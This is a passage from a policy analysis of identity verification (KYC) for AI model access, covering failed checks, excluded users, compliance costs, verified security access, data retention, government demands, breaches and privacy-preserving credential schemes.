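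These complaints come from a forum, where satisfied customers rarely post, and most lack an account from the other side. Still, there are enough of them to suggest that the problem affected more than a few people. OpenAI_Support (2025), in *"Verify Organization" Issue*, told users that the company was looking into the problem, and the page links to five related threads with 196 replies between them. But OpenAI doesn't publish how many people attempt verification, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these replies.

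### People who can't pass, however honest they are

Better photos and more patient support staff would help most of the developers above, but not people who lack a document the provider accepts. OpenAI refuses expired IDs and temporary paper driving licences, so someone whose passport has expired and whose new licence is still in the post can't verify. That problem should last only a few weeks, but a person whose government has never issued them a photo ID can't expect it to end. Verification vendors also limit which documents can be used. Stripe can check those from "over 100 countries", which may leave out several dozen.

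Providers exclude residents of unsupported countries before looking at their documents. OpenAI refuses a doctor in Shanghai who wants help translating a medical paper, just as it refuses a company that wants to copy its models. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, so a traveller who signs up from a hotel there could also be banned. The traveller can appeal and explain, but the doctor has no grounds for appeal because the provider has followed its own rules.

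Independent security researchers may have valid documents and still be unable to prove that their work is legitimate. A consultant can show a contract with a hospital, but a researcher who looks for flaws in widely used software on her own initiative often has no client to vouch for her, even though her work may help protect thousands of hospitals. A provider could accept other evidence, such as vulnerabilities she has previously reported to the affected companies, but this favours established researchers over newcomers.

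The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that some companies would avoid cybersecurity work if it brought extra scrutiny. Officials might treat fairly routine security work as risky, and entrepreneurs who found this tiresome would build something else. Cato offers a hypothetical example, not a real case. The effect is plausible for a small firm that does a little security work on the side, but less so for a specialist whose clients already vet it before giving it access to their networks.

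New companies can also attract suspicion because they are new. Didit quotes Anthropic's measures against distillation, which include "strengthened verification for educational and startup accounts". Anthropic presumably had evidence that people were opening false accounts in these categories. But a real start-up has a short payment history and few public records, so it has little evidence to show that it is legitimate.

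### Whether the costs favour large providers

Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. On BIS's low estimates, updating and certifying an identification program costs about $6,600 a year. A firm that opens 100 covered accounts in that year would pay $66 per account, not including the cost of checking customers. On BIS's high estimates, the same work costs about $43,200, but a provider with a million accounts would pay only about four cents per account.

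Large providers may also get cheaper identity checks. Trust Swiftly claims that a company with more than a million checks could build its own system and pay less than one cent for each, after a high initial development cost. That estimate is for basic software, so the quality might be lower. A small reseller may face a minimum fee. Persona's cheapest listed plan costs $250 a month, or $12.50 per person for a business with 20 new customers a month. The reseller could avoid this by using a vendor that lists no minimum, such as Stripe, so staff time is probably a bigger burden than the price of the checks.

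These amounts are a serious expense for a two-person business that resells model access. They matter much less to a company that trains models or hosts them on rented chips, which probably spends more than $43,200 on computing in a short time. The argument that customer checks protect large companies from competition is therefore stronger for resellers than for rival developers, unless the law adds much more expensive duties.

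Thresholds could reduce the burden on small companies. If they depended on a model's capability instead of the company's size, a small company that sold only ordinary models could do light checks, and attackers still couldn't get dangerous capabilities from a small seller without a full check. The company would still have to know which of its models counted as dangerous, and a public list from the regulator would make that easier than a formula would.

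Companies can also share the work of verifying users and detecting abuse. A developer who has already verified with one company on Didit's network can skip the document and selfie at another, and Didit doesn't charge for reusing the earlier check. In its cloud proposal, BIS envisaged a consortium that would give smaller providers tools and expertise for detecting abuse. A start-up that could rely on either would need fewer specialists of its own.

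Sharing verification results can spread mistakes. If every provider relied on the same verification company, the Taiwanese developer's mismatch could have locked them out of every provider. Persona already works for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared system should therefore pass on successful checks but let each provider make its own decision after a failure. It also needs a way to correct the original record, or the customer will have to explain the same error repeatedly.

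A provider that checks customers voluntarily may also lose some of them. After Anthropic introduced photo-ID checks in April 2026, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026) reported that users were announcing cancellations or a move to competitors, though nobody has published figures on how many left. A legal duty that covered every provider would remove the advantage that less careful providers get from not checking. It would also benefit large companies that have already paid for a verification system, so their support for such a law isn't proof that it would be good for competition.

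### What verified users gain

A check can also give legitimate users access they wouldn't otherwise have, because a provider that can identify some of the defenders can help them while still refusing everyone else.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests in a month to test whether a particular software flaw is exploitable, and attackers send 100 of them. A provider that refuses all 10,000 turns away 9,900 requests from defenders. If the defenders who sent three-quarters of those requests pass a know-your-customer check, the provider can answer 7,425 of them. It would still refuse the other 2,475, so the defenders who sent them are no worse off. But some attackers may also pass the check, and one successful attack could do more damage than many defensive tests prevent.

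OpenAI's programme for security work, now called Daybreak Access, is one example. It has two levels, Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. For API customers, OpenAI controls the two levels separately for each project, so the hospital could give its security team's project these capabilities without opening them to the software that writes discharge letters.

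Vetted organisations may also regain access to a model sooner after a government restricts it, as the approved users of Mythos 5 did in June 2026. Vetting helps foreign customers less if officials put American organisations first, as they did in that case.

Verification is more clearly a gain for customers when it gives them a capability that the provider would otherwise have withheld from everyone. If people could use a feature freely last year and need a passport for it this year, verification only restores what they had. In some cases, verified customers may just be getting a capability sooner. OpenAI's support staff told Chenchaohsun that some advanced models might become available more broadly without verification over time, which would make the failed check a delay rather than a permanent exclusion. A hobbyist can usually wait, but a start-up that has promised its customers a product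 by spring may not be able to.

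## Privacy and anonymity

Even a five-minute identity check takes away some of a customer's anonymity. Suppose a woman asks a model about her HIV treatment from an account with an email address and a card number. After an identity check, her questions are linked to her verified name, date of birth and face. Anyone who obtains both the questions and the identity record can connect them to her without having to work out who she is, even though the provider has learned nothing new about her health.

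Investigators can use records that link users to their prompts to find out what a suspect typed or who typed a particular prompt. Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre at Stanford Law School, describes the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data, which took the second approach. The administrator of several child-abuse sites had told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT, and the government used those prompts to ask OpenAI for his account data.

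Few people would object to that search, but the same method can also identify many innocent users. Pfefferkorn points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that a company able to find one account from a prompt can presumably list every account that sent it. Search engines already get demands for such lists. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026), the Justice Department wanted the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad" and fought it in court. A model provider that had verified its users could answer a similar demand with their legal names.

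### Who holds the records, and for how long

The table shows what an identity check adds to the data a provider already has. The last column lists what American investigators normally need to obtain the data, except in emergencies.

| Data | Who holds it | How long | What investigators need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the ID | Persona, for Anthropic's checks | Not disclosed | Subpoena or court order, depending on the holder |
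| Face scan | Persona | Until the check ends, or up to three years after the user's last contact with Persona | The same |
| Nationality | Persona, if the ID shows it | Not disclosed | The same |
| Payment details | The provider and its payment company | Separate from the limits on prompts | Subpoena |
| Network address | The provider | Separate from the limits on prompts | Subpoena |
| API prompts and answers | The provider or a cloud company | Usually up to 30 days | Warrant |
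| Safety scores | The provider | Up to seven years at Anthropic, for flagged chats | Unsettled |

The retention period for face scans comes from Persona's policy, as quoted by a customer in *We need to talk about org verification*. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* mentions a Government Accountability Office warning about the concentration of identity data at a few vendors.

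Anthropic can keep prompts for much longer than 30 days if they look suspicious. Its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows up to two years for flagged chats and up to seven for their classifier scores, which are linked to a named person if the account is verified. A customer could therefore have a bad score on file for as long as five years after the chat is deleted, when nobody can reread it to check whether the classifier was wrong.

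Customers with sensitive work often ask for zero retention, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires logs to be kept for at least 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models, on every platform. Anthropic temporarily exempts some Fable customers. According to its *API and data retention*, the company also keeps its Activity Feed, part of the compliance tools it offers to organisations, for six years.

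### Who can demand the records

The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of messages more strongly than account details. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and answers are contents, because courts have long treated search queries and web forms that way even though a computer receives them. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025), American authorities can get a customer's name or payment details with a subpoena, which usually doesn't require a judge's approval, but they need a warrant or its equivalent for prompts. xAI's policy is vaguer and lists subpoenas alongside warrants.

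The Act's list of what investigators can subpoena includes names, addresses and means of payment, but not identity documents, so they would probably need a court order to get a passport image from OpenAI. Persona may not count as a communications service when it checks someone's face, in which case an ordinary subpoena to Persona might be enough.

Governments have made few requests for user data so far, compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use AI models. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 demands for content in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led to disclosure, and 224 for account details. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that over the following six months, demands for content nearly doubled to 146 and demands for account details nearly tripled to 620. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* counts two demands for content and 20 for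 account details in the second half of 2025. These counts exclude American national security demands, which OpenAI reports only as a range, 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

Verified names could matter more in private lawsuits. OpenAI (2026) warns lawyers that it may be unable to find an account from just a name, a phone number, or a physical or network address. If it verified every user's identity, a divorce lawyer could more easily discover that the client's spouse had an account. The Act would generally stop OpenAI from handing over the conversations, but a court could order the spouse to produce them.

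Deletion schedules offer less protection than they seem to, because a court can suspend them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a judge ordered OpenAI to save ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* notes that the order also covered API answers that OpenAI would normally have deleted after 30 days. The duty to save new conversations ended that September, but the court later made OpenAI give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The order did not affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had none of their data to save.

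### Breaches at verification companies and their clients

Thieves can also steal ID images. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. Three months earlier, a breach at Tea, an app where women warn each other about men they have dated, had exposed about 72,000 images, including roughly 13,000 selfies and ID photos from its sign-up check. Tea had promised in its privacy policy to delete the selfies immediately after the check.

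Verification companies have also had security lapses. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, an Israeli verification company, had been online for more than a year, giving access to names, birth dates, nationalities and images of IDs. AU10TIX said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the login details. Persona left about 2,500 files accessible on a US government-authorised server, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). The outlet couldn't establish how sensitive the files were, and its account doesn't connect them to customers of OpenAI or Anthropic.

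In the clearest case of a data breach involving API customers, an attacker took some users' names, email addresses and approximate locations from Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used. OpenAI disclosed the breach in November 2025. It was unrelated to ID checks, and the stolen data didn't include prompts, payment details or identity documents.

Deleting identity documents promptly would have prevented much of the damage at Tea. This is harder to do for appeals like Discord's, because staff need the document until they decide the case.

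### Lawful questions people may stop asking

A journalist may need to ask how spyware infects a phone, and a virologist may need to ask about dangerous pathogens. They, like a patient with an embarrassing illness, can have good reasons not to want their names recorded with their questions. The Cato Institute predicts that many people will stop asking such questions if they know the government might review them. The prediction is plausible, but Cato doesn't measure the effect.

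The best-known measurements of how surveillance affects what people read and search for come from comparing behavior before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) tracked 282 Google search terms in 11 countries and found that searches fell for the terms people considered most sensitive.

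These studies are decent evidence that people avoid sensitive topics when they feel watched, but they don't measure how much an ID check would deter people. The effect could be much smaller than in 2013, when the news was about a government secretly collecting data on a huge scale, because a customer knows about a passport check and may trust the company that asks for it. It could also be much larger, because a long conversation about symptoms reveals far more than a visit to a Wikipedia page.

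There is some direct evidence about AI, but it concerns logging. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unpublished puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 after Anthropic began requiring 30 days of logs for the model. Many businesses also avoided the model. They wanted to protect confidential material and would presumably have made the same choice if every account had been anonymous. The evidence on identity checks is mostly anecdotal. For example, *OpenAI Non-Announcement* describes customers who cancelled their payments or dropped their projects when OpenAI asked for ID.

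Defenders of customer checks can reply that most API customers gave up their anonymity when they paid. A card payment can be traced to a bank that has verified its customer, so investigators can usually identify the account holder with two subpoenas. A hospital that signs a contract isn't anonymous either. ID checks therefore take less anonymity from paying customers than the comparison with a secret surveillance programme suggests.

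The reply is weaker on the risk of data theft. A customer can replace a stolen card number within a week, but she can't replace her face, and the provider normally doesn't have the copy of her passport that her bank holds. The reply also doesn't cover people who never paid the provider, such as free users, the hospital's doctors, or users of an app built on the API. A duty that covered them would end much real anonymity.

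### Limits in European and American law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as necessary. A provider that wants to know whether a customer is an adult would struggle to justify storing a copy of her passport for five years. The rules are stricter for face scans that identify a particular person, which a company may process only under a specific exception, usually the person's explicit consent. That consent has to be freely given, so if a provider offers no other way to verify, its customers' consent may be invalid.

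The GDPR allows companies to process ordinary personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law, so an American KYC law wouldn't qualify. A provider could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing abuse, which might justify checking an ID but not scanning a face.

The two legal systems can also conflict over disclosure. Customers in the European Economic Area contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which normally requires an order under Irish law before disclosing data. But the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. Storing the hospital's records in Europe therefore doesn't guarantee that only European courts can order their disclosure.

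In the United States, the strictest limits on face scans come from the states. Illinois requires written consent and a published deletion schedule. Companies must destroy a scan once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. This rule probably explains Persona's wording. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million, as The Next Web notes. Since 2024, each person can generally recover only once, however many times the company scanned them.

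Suppose 800 of the 20,000 riskiest accounts in the earlier cost example belong to people in Illinois, and the provider handles their consent carelessly. It could owe them $800,000, while all the automated checks cost $30,000. Banks covered by federal financial privacy law are exempt from the Illinois Act, but AI companies aren't, so lawmakers who extend banks' duties to AI companies would have to decide whether to extend the exemption too. Texas allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only its attorney general can sue.

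The Constitution limits what the government can require, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI or Anthropic choose to ask for. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous election leaflets. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is closer to a customer check because it involved a law that made people send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court struck down that law because people would be afraid to request the material.

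A law that required ID from everyone who wanted to ask a model questions might fail for the same reason. But in 2025 the Court allowed Texas to make pornography sites verify that visitors are adults, even though this burdens adults who have a right to visit them. A duty to check ID only for access to advanced hacking capabilities would be easier still to defend, since the government could argue that it regulates access to a tool and doesn't restrict ordinary questions.

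From 2007, South Korea had a much broader rule that required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services run by the same company. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012, partly because it hadn't clearly reduced abuse and users could move to foreign sites. Users of AI models can similarly move to open-weight models.

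The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but for decades courts held that people mostly lose its protection for information they give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976. In June 2026, the Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they get a person's phone location records, even from a third party (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). Prompts can be at least as revealing as location, so they have a good claim to similar protection, but a verified name looks more like a bank record.

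### Checks that reveal less

A provider can learn less about a customer by having a separate verifier do the check and return only an answer. The provider sends the customer to the verifier with a question, such as whether she is over 18. The verifier examines her passport and sends back a signed "yes", which the provider stores without learning her name. Anthropic's arrangement with Persona only partly resembles this, because Anthropic's staff can open the records. But Anthropic's consumer policy, quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, lists the result of a check separately from the images, so Anthropic could keep only the result.

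The verifier still knows who the customer is and which provider she uses. Because the provider doesn't have her name, it can't check it against next month's sanctions list or give it to the police after an attack. It also can't tell whether she has opened ten accounts, unless the verifier sends a code calculated from her passport number and a secret key. The code would be the same each time she applied to that provider, so the provider could ban it. Every other provider would receive a different code for her.

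If the verifier keeps its records, the police can still identify a customer by asking the provider for her code and the verifier for the matching name. A verifier could also tell the provider whether listed parties own half of a company, but it would have to repeat the check whenever the owners changed.

A digital credential avoids calling on a verifier each time:

1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks the person once and puts a signed file of facts about her on her phone.
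2. The provider asks for one fact, for example whether she is a US citizen.
3. The phone sends that fact with evidence that the issuer signed it.
4. The provider checks the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer.

In simple versions, the issuer signs a list of scrambled facts and the phone reveals only one of them. The signature is the same each time, so two companies could compare signatures and recognise a shared customer. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this with a calculation that proves to the provider that the phone holds a valid signature without revealing the signature.

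A credential showing whether someone counts as a foreign person could have let Anthropic comply with the June 2026 order without cutting off all users or learning anyone's name. OpenAI and Anthropic currently refuse digital IDs. EU countries are due to offer their residents digital identity wallets designed to reveal only selected facts by the end of 2026, so such credentials may become practical in Europe first.

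The same privacy makes credentials a poor fit for some KYC duties. If neither the provider nor the issuer can tell who used a credential and where, nobody can trace an attacker later. Sanctions screening needs a name, because a reviewer may have to compare it with the aliases and different spellings on the lists. Verifying a company's ownership is harder still, because someone would have to certify the owners, and FinCEN no longer collects that information from American companies.

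One way to restore tracing is to have the phone send the customer's encrypted name, along with proof that it encrypted the right name. Only an independent trustee has the key, and a court can order the trustee to decrypt the name after an attack. Unless that happens, the customer stays anonymous to the provider. But the trustee's key would be very valuable to a thief, and a government could use the same legal power to have thousands of names decrypted.

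A provider can store identity records separately from prompts and still check owners, screen names and trace attackers. It gives each account a random number and stores the account's prompts under that number. A second system, with different staff and encryption keys, holds the list that matches numbers to names. To link names to prompts, an employee must give a reason and get a colleague's approval. A thief who breaks into one system gets only the prompts or only the names, but a court can order the provider to combine them.

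The prompts may still identify someone. A discharge letter contains the patient's name, whatever number the provider files it under. The hospital's scrambled usernames can also be traced if the scrambling formula is public and uses no secret key. Anyone with a staff list could then run all 400 doctors' usernames through the formula and match them in seconds.

Providers are also trying to monitor prompts without letting their staff read them. OpenAI offers a form of zero retention in which automated checks use storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic began introducing a similar option in autumn 2026. This hides the text from the provider's employees and keeps it out of the provider's storage. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the provider's software still has to read the prompts. Customers therefore have to trust that the software reports only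 what the company says it does.

Investigators might then have to ask the hospital for its prompts. Google made a comparable change after warrants for the location data of everyone near a crime scene had grown to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Pfefferkorn recounts that Google changed how it stored this data and could no longer comply with those warrants. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether a court could still make it retrieve logs from a customer's servers.
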